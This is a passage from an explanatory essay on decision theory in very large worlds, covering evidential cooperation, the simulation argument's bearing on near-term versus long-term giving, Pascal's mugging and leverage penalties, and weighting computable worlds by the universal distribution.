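A less obvious assumption is that the gambles turn out independently, or at least that their results become unrelated at great distances. This holds for roulette wheels but not for many moral gambles. Suppose that the 1 in 37 is the probability that a certain kind of animal is conscious, and the gamble is to rescue 38 of these animals instead of one human. (Assume that if they are conscious, each counts as much as a person.) The animals are conscious either everywhere or nowhere, so all the gamblers win or lose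 together. With 1,000 people choosing alike, the square-root utility of the certain rescue is still 31.6, but the expected utility of the gamble is √38,000/37, or about 5.3. The certain rescue is six times as good, however many people choose.

So the argument applies to risks that depend on local luck, such as whether a rescue boat arrives in time. It is much weaker when the risk is that a whole approach is misguided, which often worries people who donate to unusual causes.

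Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty also gives cautious people a reason to accept risk, and it does not depend on any correlation between their choices. Consider the gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and let x be any total value for the world. Winning raises the world's value to at least x if the background value was up to two lives below x. Losing lowers it below x if the background value was less than one life above x. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching x as long as the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of two over a range of three lives. When the uncertainty is wide and has thick tails, the density hardly changes over three lives, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching x, whatever x is.

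Causal theorists can also accept Tarsney's argument, which lets people turn down some long shots that expected value would require them to take. Correlated choices remove that permission for evidential theorists. If a trillion people each take an independent one-in-a-billion chance, about a thousand will succeed, so an evidential theorist whose choice is correlated with theirs is no longer considering a long shot. In the animal case, though, Tarsney's argument has the same weakness as Wilkinson's. It requires the background to be independent of the gamble, but if that kind of animal is conscious, there is also more value (or suffering) everywhere else.

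### Cooperating with people who have other goals

The correlated people discussed so far all want the same thing. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that an evidential theorist should also cooperate with distant people who have different values, an idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds.

Suppose 2,000 donors live too far apart ever to communicate. Half want to reduce suffering and half want to preserve knowledge, and each cares about her goal everywhere. Each donor can fund a pure project that produces 4 units of her own goal, or a mixed project that produces 3 units of each goal. If everyone funds pure projects, the world gets 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 units of each goal. If everyone funds mixed projects, it gets 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 units of each, which both groups prefer.

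This is a prisoner's dilemma with 2,000 players. A causal theorist funds the pure project, because it produces one more unit of what she wants and nobody will ever know. An evidential theorist asks what her choice indicates about the others. Suppose that choosing the mixed project raises the probability that each other donor does so by c. She expects to gain 3 × 1,000 × c units from the other group, and to lose 1 unit herself and 999 × c from her own group. The mixed project is better if

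3,000c > 1 + 999c

which is true for any c above 0.05%. In a large enough world, then, even very weak evidence could be enough.

That result assumes that her choice is as strong evidence about the other group as about her own. If it raised the probability by ten percentage points for people who share her values but only one point for the rest, she would expect to gain 30 units and lose about 101. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suspects that correlations are lopsided in this way. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a more sympathetic introduction to the subject, also accepts that the link between two agents' choices weakens as they become less alike.

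### Which compromise?

The donors' compromise was easy to find because the two groups were symmetric. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a case where a compromise is harder to find. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goal. Alice gets one unit of utility for every unit spent on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns. He gets √(2s) units of utility when one person spends s units on it, and his total is the sum of what he gets from Alice's spending and from his own.

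If each pursues only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. This is wasteful, because the last units Bob spends on his goal add little, while the first unit Alice could spend on it would add a lot. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets √4 + √4 = 4, so both are better off.

Many other arrangements would also be better for both. If each spends the same amount s on Bob, both gain as long as s is between 1.25 and 2.5, with Bob preferring the top of that range and Alice the bottom. Because Alice and Bob can't talk, they can't bargain over the amount, and each has to guess which arrangement the other will think of.

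Oesterheld suggested that everyone maximise a sum of all the cooperators' utilities, rescaled to be comparable. Treutlein proves that any efficient compromise amounts to everyone maximising the same weighted sum. But choosing the weights by a general rule for rescaling can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. An unweighted sum, for example, leaves Bob worse off. It is highest when each person spends 0.5 units on his goal, which gives Alice 14 and Bob only 2, so Bob would have no reason to take part.

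Treutlein prefers to treat the choice as a bargaining problem, and thinks distant people might independently arrive at the mathematician John Nash's solution. In that solution, the parties choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would have had without a deal. Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8.

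### How much there is to gain

Real cooperators wouldn't know who the others were or what they wanted. Treutlein handles this by sorting agents into types, where a type is a set of values and circumstances. If there are n agents and n is large, the expected utility of an agent of type t is roughly

EU(t) ≈ (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × u(s, t)

Here s ranges over all the types, p(s | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to another agent being of type s, and u(s, t) is how much good an agent of type s does by the standards of type t. The formula leaves out what the agent does with her own resources, because it is a tiny part of the total. It also assumes that the value in different places adds up, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares about average wellbeing across the universe.

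The gains from trade depend on how likely each agent thinks it is that others have different values. An agent who is sure that everyone shares her values has nobody to trade with. Treutlein calculates the gains for two types with equal resources who follow Nash's solution. The benefit each type gets from resources grows with their square root in one version and with their logarithm, which flattens out much faster, in the other. The logarithmic figures below are for agents with a billion units of resources each.

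| Probability that another agent shares your values | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

The square-root column falls quickly because of what Armstrong called a "double decrease". When each type thinks the other is rare, it expects less help from the other and gives it less. At 50%, each agent spends half of her resources on the other type's goal, but at 75% she spends only a tenth. With logarithmic returns she still spends a quarter at 75%, because the first small share of resources does nearly as much good as a large one.

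In the model, doubting that distant agents are evidential theorists, or that their choices are correlated with one's own, has the same effect as believing that such agents are rare. So a person who is 90% sure that her choices are uncorrelated with those of people with other values should expect much smaller gains than the 41% or 93% in the top row. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which will differ from one goal to another.

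Treutlein also asks whether cooperation would be stable. Any arrangement that leaves every type at least as well off as if everyone pursued their own goals is stable in the sense that it is a "dependency equilibrium", a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. This means that there are consistent beliefs about how people's choices are correlated under which nobody expects to do better by choosing differently. But so many arrangements meet this condition that it doesn't settle which one to choose.

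A bigger worry is that two types might do better by cooperating only with each other, which may harm a third type. Treutlein shows that in some cases, every arrangement that leaves all types at least as well off as no cooperation would give some subgroup a reason to break away. It is also unclear what "no cooperation" means here, since the types never hold talks that could fail.

These problems stem from a circularity that Treutlein acknowledges. The calculation for the 2,000 donors took c as given, as if an agent could find out how other people's choices depend on hers before deciding what to do. But the others are trying to work out the same thing about her, and their conclusions may depend on how she goes about deciding. Nobody has a full theory of how to form such beliefs.

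### What cooperators would do differently

If this view is right, campaigning for one's own moral views may achieve less than it seems to. An evidential theorist who spends her money on persuading people to share her values has evidence that distant people with other values are doing the same, and these efforts may largely cancel out. Oesterheld concluded that some such campaigns could be ineffective, even if each one persuades many people locally.

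The view also implies that people should pay more attention to what they are unusually good at. Suppose a person cares most about reducing suffering but is much better placed to preserve knowledge. By working to preserve knowledge, she gains evidence that people who care about knowledge but are better placed to reduce suffering are working to reduce suffering. She can therefore expect less suffering overall without changing her values.

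Treutlein adds that if the gains from cooperation are vast, it becomes more important that advanced AI systems adopt the views about decision theory that people would hold after careful reflection, but warns that promoting this kind of cooperation could make other risks from AI worse. LessWrong's reading list on the subject, *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes Lukas Finnveden's 2023 essay *ECL with AI*, which discusses cooperation with partners that include AI systems.

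Zach Stein-Perlman's *Universes can specialize* (2026) takes the idea of comparative advantage further, suggesting that each universe should produce whatever it is comparatively best at, as if for a market that spans all of them. Suppose that each of two universes can make either 2 units of the good its own inhabitants want or 10 units of a good that only the other's inhabitants want. If both produce for their own inhabitants, each gets 2 units of the good it wants, but if they produce for each other, each gets 10.

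Most earlier discussion was about compromise goods, like the donors' mixed projects, which serve several values at once. Stein-Perlman thinks specialisation matters more. If a tenth of universes were far better at producing most goods, the rest might do best to supply something stranger, such as a small structure that somebody wants to exist in as many universes as possible.

Specialisation also requires a larger sacrifice. A donor who funds a mixed project still gets 3 of the 4 units she could have had, even if nobody else cooperates, while an agent who specialises gives up everything she could have made for herself. In the example, she loses 2 units for a chance of 10, so specialising would have to raise the probability that the other universe specialises by more than 20 percentage points. One commenter on *Universes can specialize* doubts that such a trade is possible, because we would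 first have to learn what people in other universes are likely to want. An agent who guesses wrong has made 10 units of something that nobody values.

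## The view that short-lived simulations raise the value of near-term help

An agent's simulated copies care about the same things she does and seem to face the same choices, so she can cooperate with them without having to guess what they want, as she would with strangers in other universes. If their simulation stops after a few decades, the copies can help the people around them but can't affect the distant future. Some writers conclude that anyone who might be such a copy, or might have many of them, should give more weight to help that works soon.

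### How likely is it that we are in a simulation?

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true:

- Almost all civilisations at our stage fail to develop the technology to simulate whole populations of conscious people.
- Almost all civilisations that develop it run few or no simulations of people like us.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two claims are both false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Someone who can't tell which kind she is should then assign equal credence to being each of these people. Bostrom estimated that a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

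The argument leaves open which claim is true, and Thomas (2024) writes in *Simulation Expectation* that Bostrom seems to give the third a probability of about 1/3. Thomas argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, even if simulations will probably never exist. Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are then at least 10 to 1. This is because the 90% and 10% chances give nine units of probability to being unsimulated in a world without simulations and one unit to being unsimulated in a world with them. Being simulated gets 100 units, because a world with simulations has 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The odds of being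 simulated are therefore 100 to 10, a probability of about 91%.

Carlsmith objects that Thomas first accepts that we are very unlikely to be unsimulated in a world full of simulations, then ignores this in the next step. Someone who accepts it could lower her credence that she is unsimulated in such a world, instead of holding it at a ninth of her credence in a world without simulations. If she keeps 90% on a world without simulations and divides the other 10% evenly among the people in the simulation-rich world, her credence that she is simulated is only 9.9%. The two disagree about how to interpret a 10% forecast of a simulation-rich world. Thomas applies it only on the assumption that we are unsimulated, because otherwise we have little evidence about the ground level of reality. Carlsmith thinks the simulation argument should change the forecast itself.

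Finding simulations in our world wouldn't necessarily make it more likely that we are in one. Suppose the ground-level world runs 100 simulated worlds of equal population, and each of those runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations, and 100 of those are themselves simulated. Someone who finds simulations in her world should therefore lower her odds of being simulated from 10,100 to 1 to 100 to 1.

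Philosophers' estimates of the chance that we live in a simulation vary widely. Chalmers puts it at 25% or more. In *Let’s hope we’re not living in a simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) puts it at 0.1% to 1%, which he still thinks is high enough to worry about.

### Living more for today

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) that if few simulations run through all of human history, a simulated world is more likely to end soon than a real one. He concluded that, other things being equal, someone who might be simulated should care less about her own future and humanity's, and live more for today.

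Hanson expects simulations to have limits because detail is expensive. He imagines one that lets a future guest attend a party at the turn of the millennium. It runs for one night and contains only the people in the building and a few whom they can see from it. A simulated partygoer has no reason to save for retirement, which will never come, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, which doesn't exist. (Hanson also advises people to be entertaining, in case simulators switch off dull worlds.)

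Schwitzgebel also thinks a simulation could well be small or brief. People today run many small simulations, as games and scientific projects, while planet-sized ones such as climate models don't represent individuals. Another writer expects simulators to stop each run when its inhabitants learn to make their own simulations, since simulations within simulations would overload the original computer. Thomas quotes this writer, as does Tomasik (2016) in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*.

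The effect on ordinary decisions depends on how likely a short simulation is. Suppose a donor can fund immediate aid worth 90 units or a project worth 100 units in thirty years, and she thinks half of all simulations would end before then. If she is 25% confident that she is simulated, the project's expected value is 87.5 units and she should fund the aid, but if she is only 1% confident, it is 99.5 units and she should fund the project.

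This discount is small compared with the value some people place on the far future. Someone 99% sure that her world would soon end would divide the value of long-term work by 100. If she had originally thought the work 10³⁰ times as valuable as immediate aid, she would still think it 10²⁸ times as valuable.

### Tomasik's calculation

Claims of that size come from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. One of Bostrom's estimates is that 10⁵² people could live in the future that begins on Earth. Tomasik uses "far-future fanaticism" for the view that short-term benefits are negligible compared with that future, except through their effects on it. He held roughly this view until about 2013.

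His main concern is suffering, including that of wild animals. One of his examples of near-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His long-term example is spreading the idea that detailed simulations of ecosystems are wrong because of the suffering they would contain. He treats each action as if it had effects only in its own period, and compares the two using five quantities. His unit of experience is one year of a typical human's conscious life.

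| Symbol | Meaning | Tomasik's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | Experience on Earth over the next century or two | E/N is perhaps below 10⁻³⁰ |
| N | Experience that an average civilisation's computers will later produce | |
| T | How much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, because it may be more intense and easier to control | 10⁴ |
| D | Discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future | 10⁻³ |
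| F | Share of N that consists of detailed simulations of planets at about our stage | 10⁻⁶ |

An average civilisation begins on one planet with E units of near-term experience. Its computers later produce N × F units in simulations of such planets. If each simulated planet also contains about E units, the number of simulated planets for each original is

K = N × F / E

This assumes that simulators copy each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is.

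Tomasik first applies SSA, taking as the reference class all humans who think they live on Earth before the colonisation of space. The probability of being on an original planet is then 1/(1 + K). Long-term work achieves N × T × D there and nothing in a short simulation. Near-term help achieves E in either place. The expected values of long-term work (L) and near-term help (S) are therefore

L = N × T × D / (1 + K)

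S = E

Dividing one by the other and substituting for K gives

L/S = N × T × D / (E + N × F) = T × D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik gives a small example in which the average civilisation's future contains 6.5 times as much experience as its home planet, and there are three simulated planets for each original. The chance of being on an original is 1/4, so L/S is 1/4 × 6.5 × T × D, or about 1.6 × T × D.

Tomasik's estimates for the real world give an L/S ratio of 10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷, so long-term work is ten million times as valuable as near-term help. If there were no simulations and E/N were 10⁻³⁰, the ratio would be 10³¹, so simulations reduce it by a factor of 10²⁴. With simulations, L/S also can never exceed T × D / F, however large the future is.

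### When near-term help wins

Tomasik gives reasons for his estimates but doesn't claim they are accurate. He sets T = 10⁴ to allow for the possibility that 0.01% of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours. D combines two discounts. The first reflects greater uncertainty about long-term effects. Someone might be 75% sure that a near-term action helps but only 53% sure that a long-term one does. The chance of helping then exceeds the chance of harming by 50 percentage points in the near term and 6 in the long term, which he treats as a discount of about ten. The second is a discount of 100, because later generations may undo our work. For F, he supposes that one part in 10,000 of future experience belongs to simulations of the past, and that 1% of those cover a period like ours.

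The next table keeps D at 10⁻³ and shows L/S for other values of T and F.

| | F = 10⁻¹⁵ | F = 10⁻⁶ | F = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| T = 1 | 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Near-term help is worth more when F is larger than T × D (ignoring the tiny E/N). Tomasik's values make T × D equal to 10, while F is a share and cannot exceed 1. More simulations could therefore reverse the ranking only if future experience were also less intense than he supposes, or harder to influence.

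Low T and high F could easily occur together. If future civilisations run simulations mainly to study history, a large share of them may cover periods like ours, and the experiences in them will be about as intense as our own. If T is 1, near-term help is the better choice once F exceeds one in a thousand.

This result depends on the discount D. Simulated planets use only part of a civilisation's computing power, so all the near-term futures together contain less experience than the far future. Near-term help can have the higher expected value only because it is easier to do reliably. Tomasik notes that people who want to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount, since later generations can't undo their success as they can abandon a moral idea. Without the factor of 100 for later generations, his estimate of L/S would rise to 10⁹.

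### One person or all her copies

The calculation so far treats the agent as a single person who may or may not be simulated, and it counts only what she causes. Tomasik repeats it with a method inspired by Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, under which you should think of yourself as all your copies at once. You then have one original copy for every K simulated ones, and whatever you decide, they all do. Long-term work succeeds only for the original, and near-term help succeeds for everyone:

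L = N × T × D

S = (1 + K) × E

The ratio L/S is the same as before. SSA with CDT divides the value of long-term work by 1 + K, because the agent is probably not the original, while the other method multiplies the value of near-term help by 1 + K, because all the copies provide it. In the small example, with T and D set to 1, L is 1.625 and S is 1 under SSA with CDT, and L is 6.5 and S is 4 under the other method.

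Tomasik finds the same ratio if the simulated people are not exact copies and might choose differently from the original. An agent who can't tell which of these people she is can then again divide her credence among them. He admits he is somewhat confused about how to reason when a person doesn't know which mind is hers.

### Acting as if unsimulated

One response is to ignore the possibility that we are simulated, because our choices have vast consequences only if we are not. Tomasik quotes a comparison attributed to Michael Vassar: if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

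When the number of simulations is known, the formula already takes this into account by multiplying the small chance of being on an original planet by the vast N. The response is much stronger if simulations may not exist at all. Suppose an agent gives a 99% chance to a future without simulations and a 1% chance to one in which F is 10⁻⁶. If she follows SSA and CDT, she is about 99% confident that she is unsimulated. Near-term help is worth E to her in every case, and long-term work is worth about 10³¹ × E, so the possibility of simulations hardly changes the ratio.

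Tomasik replies that near-term help also has vast stakes, because the agent's copies repeat it. If E/N is 10⁻³⁰ and F is 10⁻⁶, there are 10²⁴ simulated planets for each original. A 1% chance of that many copies gives near-term help an expected value of about 10²² × E. Long-term work is still worth 10³¹ × E, so the ratio of long-term to near-term value is 10⁹. The agent's 99% confidence that there are no simulations therefore raises the ratio only a hundredfold, from 10⁷ to 10⁹, which is still far below 10³¹.

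The two methods therefore agree when the number of simulations is fixed but can differ enormously when it is uncertain. A causal theorist who follows SIA would also get 10⁹, because SIA strongly favours the future with 10²⁴ times as many people in her position. The Napoleon argument gives a causal theorist who follows SSA a good reason to act as if she were not simulated, but it fails for someone who counts her copies' good deeds as results of her own choice.

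### Which simulations count

Some simulations might last long enough to have far futures of their own, so long-term work would matter inside them too. Tomasik considers a world that runs two such simulations, each a fifth as large as itself. He treats this as a case in which F is extremely small, because nearly all of a long simulation's computing goes to the period after planets like ours. So small an F would restore most of the far future's advantage. If F were 10⁻²⁰, his other estimates would give a ratio of 10²¹. He doubts anyone can be confident that F is so small, because short simulations take less computing and most processes on today's computers are short-lived.

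Very small simulations change who benefits from near-term help. In a simulation of only a few people, an agent can help her friends but not distant strangers or wild animals, because they aren't simulated. Tomasik suggests that simulations without animals might be 5 or 20 times as common as those with animals. At 20 to 1, a choice to help people nearby would be repeated about 21 times as often as a choice to help animals. He calls this perhaps the first good justification for giving slightly more moral weight to those near us. But he thinks it may be hard to fake convincing friends and strangers without simulating everyone.

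Another objection is that repeating the same experience doesn't add much value. If a thousand simulations contain the same person in the same pain, relieving it in all of them might matter little more than relieving it once. Tomasik finds this implausible, partly because of an argument from Bostrom. In an infinite universe, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so if each experience counted only once, our actions couldn't make experiences better or worse overall. Tomasik also expects different simulators to produce slightly different versions of each person. But he concedes that someone who also counts near-copies as one will find his argument less convincing.

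Doubts about whether simulated people are conscious barely change the ratio between the value of long-term work and the value of near-term help. They reduce the value of helping simulated copies, but most minds in the far future would probably be digital too. If there is a 10% chance that digital minds are conscious, the expected value of long-term work falls by a factor of about ten, and so does the part of near-term help's value that comes from simulations.

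Gravel lawns might reduce total animal experience very little, because if simulations with fewer animals need less computing power, simulators might use the difference to run more of them. Suppose a simulation contains 10,000 units of animal experience for each unit of human experience, and its inhabitants cut the animal population by 90%. The same computing power could then run 9.991 times as many simulations, each with 1,000 units of animal experience, so total animal experience would fall only from 10,000 units to 9,991. Tomasik thinks extra simulations would usually offset less of the reduction than this, because simulators may need only so many simulations and some of the computation goes to things like weather, but he calls the possibility worrying.

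He concludes that long-term work probably still has the higher expected value, but by much less than its supporters assume. He personally favours a mix of near-term help, long-term work and further research.

### Pascal's mugging

Tomasik's ratio stops growing once N is large enough, and we can use similar reasoning to resist people who make enormous promises. Yudkowsky named the problem of such promises "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 and returned to it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A shabby stranger claims to run our world as a simulation and offers to save a googolplex lives if you give him $5. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. You are almost certain he is lying, but the expected number of lives saved is still enormous unless your probability that he is honest is around one in a googolplex or lower.

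A standard way to assign initial probabilities is to halve the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. This might protect you if the stranger offered to save only a googol lives, since a hypothesis that takes more than 332 bits has a probability below one in a googol. But a googolplex has a short description, so the same rule cannot make an offer to save a googolplex lives improbable enough. Far larger numbers also have short descriptions, so the possible benefits grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and the expected-utility sum does not converge.

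Hanson suggested a further reduction in probability, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. In a world of N people, only a handful can each have sole control over what happens to everyone else. If you don't know who you are, your chance of being one of them is roughly k/N, where k is a constant. The expected number of people you can save is then N × k/N = k, however large N is, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more.

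Tomasik reaches a similar result by counting copies. A universe with enough computing power for a stranger to save N people can also contain liars, pranks and hallucinations in numbers proportional to N. Almost all the copies of you who hear such an offer will therefore hear a false one.

Even with the leverage penalty, refusing isn't always the best choice. If k is 1, your $5 saves one life on average, which is a bargain. The total can also be infinite, because infinitely many values of N are possible and each adds about k. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty.

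His main objection is that a leverage penalty could override any amount of evidence. Suppose the sky tears open and shows the stranger at the controls of the simulation. If you began with a probability of one in a googolplex that he was honest, then to believe him you would need evidence about a googolplex times as likely if he is honest as if he isn't. No human could have such evidence, because the chance that your brain produced the experience by accident is greater than one in a googolplex. You would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every observation if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

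You might still pay. Suppose what you see is a billion times as likely if the stranger is honest as if the stranger is lying. Your probability that the stranger is honest then rises from 1/N to a billion/N. The expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, whatever N is, so your willingness to pay depends on how strong the evidence is, not on how many lives the stranger promises to save. Yudkowsky thinks this is better than ignoring the hole in the sky, but he is uneasy about paying someone who you think is almost certainly still lying. If he saw the hole, he would question whether his initial probability had been right. Tomasik is more willing to stay suspicious, since a universe with that much computing power could contain a vast number of fake holes.

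Yudkowsky doesn't think the penalty makes it absurd to believe we can affect humanity's long-term future. He supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. Under the penalty, the initial probability of having as much influence as we seem to have is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides enough if only early humans have such experiences. But if 10²⁰ simulations contain the same experience for every time it occurs in unsimulated reality, a person's probable influence on the future falls by a factor of about 10²⁰, the same dilution that Tomasik calculates.

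Yudkowsky also asks what reality would have to be like for the combined penalty to be literally correct. His best guess is that every computable world would exist, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest program, and that each world would divide its weight among everything inside it.

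## The view that all computable worlds exist and must be weighted

If every computable world exists, an agent has to decide how much each one counts instead of which one is actual. These weights replace probabilities in her expected-utility sum. This often doesn't change which option is best, but it can, and with some utility functions it leaves the sum undefined.

### Programs and mathematical structures

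In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on one big computer. Each world is the output of a program. Time in a world passes in steps, and a finite number of bits describes the world's state at each step. The Programmer interleaves the programs, giving the first program every second computing step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on. Every program therefore eventually gets as many steps as it needs, and the inhabitants of the worlds never notice the wait.

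Schmidhuber thinks the hypothesis that all computable worlds exist is simpler than the hypothesis that only ours does. A few lines of code can list every possible sequence of a thousand coin tosses, but a program that prints one typical sequence has to contain about a thousand bits of information about it. Similarly, a very short program can run all the worlds, while a program that runs only one, with its particular history of random events, would probably be very long.

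The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), arguing that every mathematical structure exists physically. A structure is a set of abstract objects with relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition. If only some structures were physically real, we would have to explain why those ones were, and Tegmark doubts that anyone could. He denies that everything imaginable would then exist, because people can imagine many things that have no precise mathematical definition.

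There are more mathematical structures than computable worlds. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so we could list them all, but no such list could include every structure. Some structures contain relations that no program can compute, such as the one that pairs each program with "yes" if it halts and "no" if it runs forever. Others contain continuous quantities. A typical real number has infinitely many digits, so a program could never finish reading it.

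Tegmark also considers a narrower "Computable Universe Hypothesis", which admits only structures whose relations a program can work out in a finite number of steps. This is close to Schmidhuber's view, except that Schmidhuber's programs generate a world's history step by step, while Tegmark's only have to define the relations within it. Tegmark concedes that virtually all successful physical theories violate the narrower hypothesis, because they use real numbers.

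The choice between these hypotheses affects how an agent could weight the worlds. Tegmark once suggested that all structures should have equal weight. Schmidhuber replies in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that this is impossible with infinitely many structures, because any equal weight above zero would sum to infinity.

### The universal distribution

Schmidhuber's alternative is the universal distribution, which gives more weight to whatever short programs can produce. To define it, take a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. Each time it asks for the next bit of its program, toss a coin and enter 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The chance of entering a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. The weight of an output x is the chance that this procedure produces it:

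m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x

Each program has to mark its own end, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. This guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. They may add up to less, because some programs never finish, but we can rescale them. (Similar definitions cover worlds that go on forever.)

Suppose a 10-bit program produces world A, a 13-bit program produces world B, and no others matter. A has weight 1/1,024 and B has weight 1/8,192, so after rescaling to sum to 1, their shares are 8/9 and 1/9. If a 12-bit program also produces B, it adds 1/4,096 to B's weight, and the shares become 8/11 and 3/11.

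This weighting favours regular worlds. Suppose one world always follows simple laws, and another follows them until tomorrow and then breaks down in some particular way. Both exist, but a program for the second also has to describe the breakdown. If that takes 50 extra bits, the second world has about a quadrillionth of the weight of the first. Someone who doesn't know which of the two she is in should therefore expect the laws to hold tomorrow.

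Schmidhuber later preferred a "speed prior", which also gives less weight to worlds that take longer to compute. On this prior, the probability that our universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. A project that would produce 100 units of value only if the universe lasted 1,024 times as long as it has so far would have an expected value of less than 0.1 units. The choice of weights can therefore matter a great deal to someone who cares about the distant future.

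### From worlds to observers

Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) extended the universal distribution from worlds to the observers inside them. The idea is now called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes an "observer-moment" as a piece of conscious experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under UDASSA, observers should reason as if their present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the universal distribution.

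A program could contain a complete description of your mind, but it would be very long. Finney suspects that most of your weight comes from shorter programs with two parts, one that generates a world and one that locates you in it. If the parts are u and l bits long, the program adds 2^−(u + l) to your weight. Suppose one observer lives in a world that takes 100 bits to generate, and locating her takes another 50. A second observer's world takes 110 bits, but she lives next to a landmark, so locating her takes only 35. The second world has 1/1,024 of the first world's weight, but the second observer has 32 times the first observer's weight, because her program is 145 bits long instead of 150.

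Finney says that more copies of an observer-moment give it more weight. How much more seems to depend on how the program locates them. If it uses 10-bit addresses, there are 1,024 possible addresses, and each copy at its own address gets 1/1,024 of the world's weight. Two copies then have twice the weight of one. But if the program searches for everyone with the same experience and picks one by number, picking one of 1,024 copies takes 10 bits, so all the copies together have only the weight that one copy would have had alone.

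Under SIA, a world with twice as many copies of you always becomes twice as probable. UDASSA gives the same result when the shortest programs for picking out the copies use their addresses, but not when they number the copies. Someone who accepts UDASSA therefore needn't share the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence in the more populous universe.

### From probabilities to shares

In an ordinary decision, P(W) is the probability that W is the one actual world. If all the worlds exist, w(W) is the share of the total weight that belongs to W. Let v(A and W) be the value in W if the agent chooses A. The two calculations are then

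One actual world: Σ P(W) × U(v(A and W))

All worlds exist: U(Σ w(W) × v(A and W))

The agent in the second case is sure that all the worlds exist, so she can add up their weighted values before she applies her utility function.

The donor in the earlier example can fund either a rescue with a 50% chance of saving ten lives or a clinic that will certainly save four. In this version, the rescue succeeds in worlds with half of the total weight and fails in the rest. If her utility is linear in lives saved, her choice is the same whether one world exists or all of them do. But if her utility is the square root of the weighted total of lives saved, she chooses the clinic if only one world exists and the rescue if all of them do.

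| | Rescue | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| One actual world, linear utility | 5 | 4 |
| All worlds exist, linear utility | 5 | 4 |
| One actual world, square root | ½ × √10 = 1.58 | √4 = 2 |
| All worlds exist, square root of combined total | √5 = 2.24 | √4 = 2 |

If only one world exists, the rescue might save nobody, so the clinic is the safer choice. If all the worlds exist, the rescue is certain to save five lives in the weighted total, so it carries no risk. This result depends on her applying the square root to the combined total. If she thinks additional good things are worth less only when they are in the same world, she should take the square root in each world first and then average. The rescue then scores 1.58, and she should fund the clinic.

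The existence of other worlds also doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. If the rescue succeeds only when the trillionth digit of π is even, it succeeds in every world or in none. If she thinks both outcomes are equally likely, she should again choose the clinic.

She might also care about how value is distributed among the worlds. Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, makes this point about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg and surgeons offer to replace it by copying the other one. He would accept a small risk to himself. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. He is much less willing to accept this, and being told that the copy is in another branch with very low weight doesn't make him more willing.

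Price concludes that choosing for many real people resembles dividing goods among a group, where fairness may matter as well as the total. He adds that it would be reasonable to refuse to discount people in low-weight branches. The comparison with dividing goods applies equally well to computable worlds. Refusing to discount is harder to maintain there, because infinitely many worlds cannot all have the same positive share of the total weight.

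### Weights as facts and weights as care

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the universal distribution does too. Schmidhuber doesn't think this matters much. A translator can convert programs for one computer into programs for another, and if the translator is c bits long, the weights can differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. With enough data, two people who use different computers will also make similar predictions.

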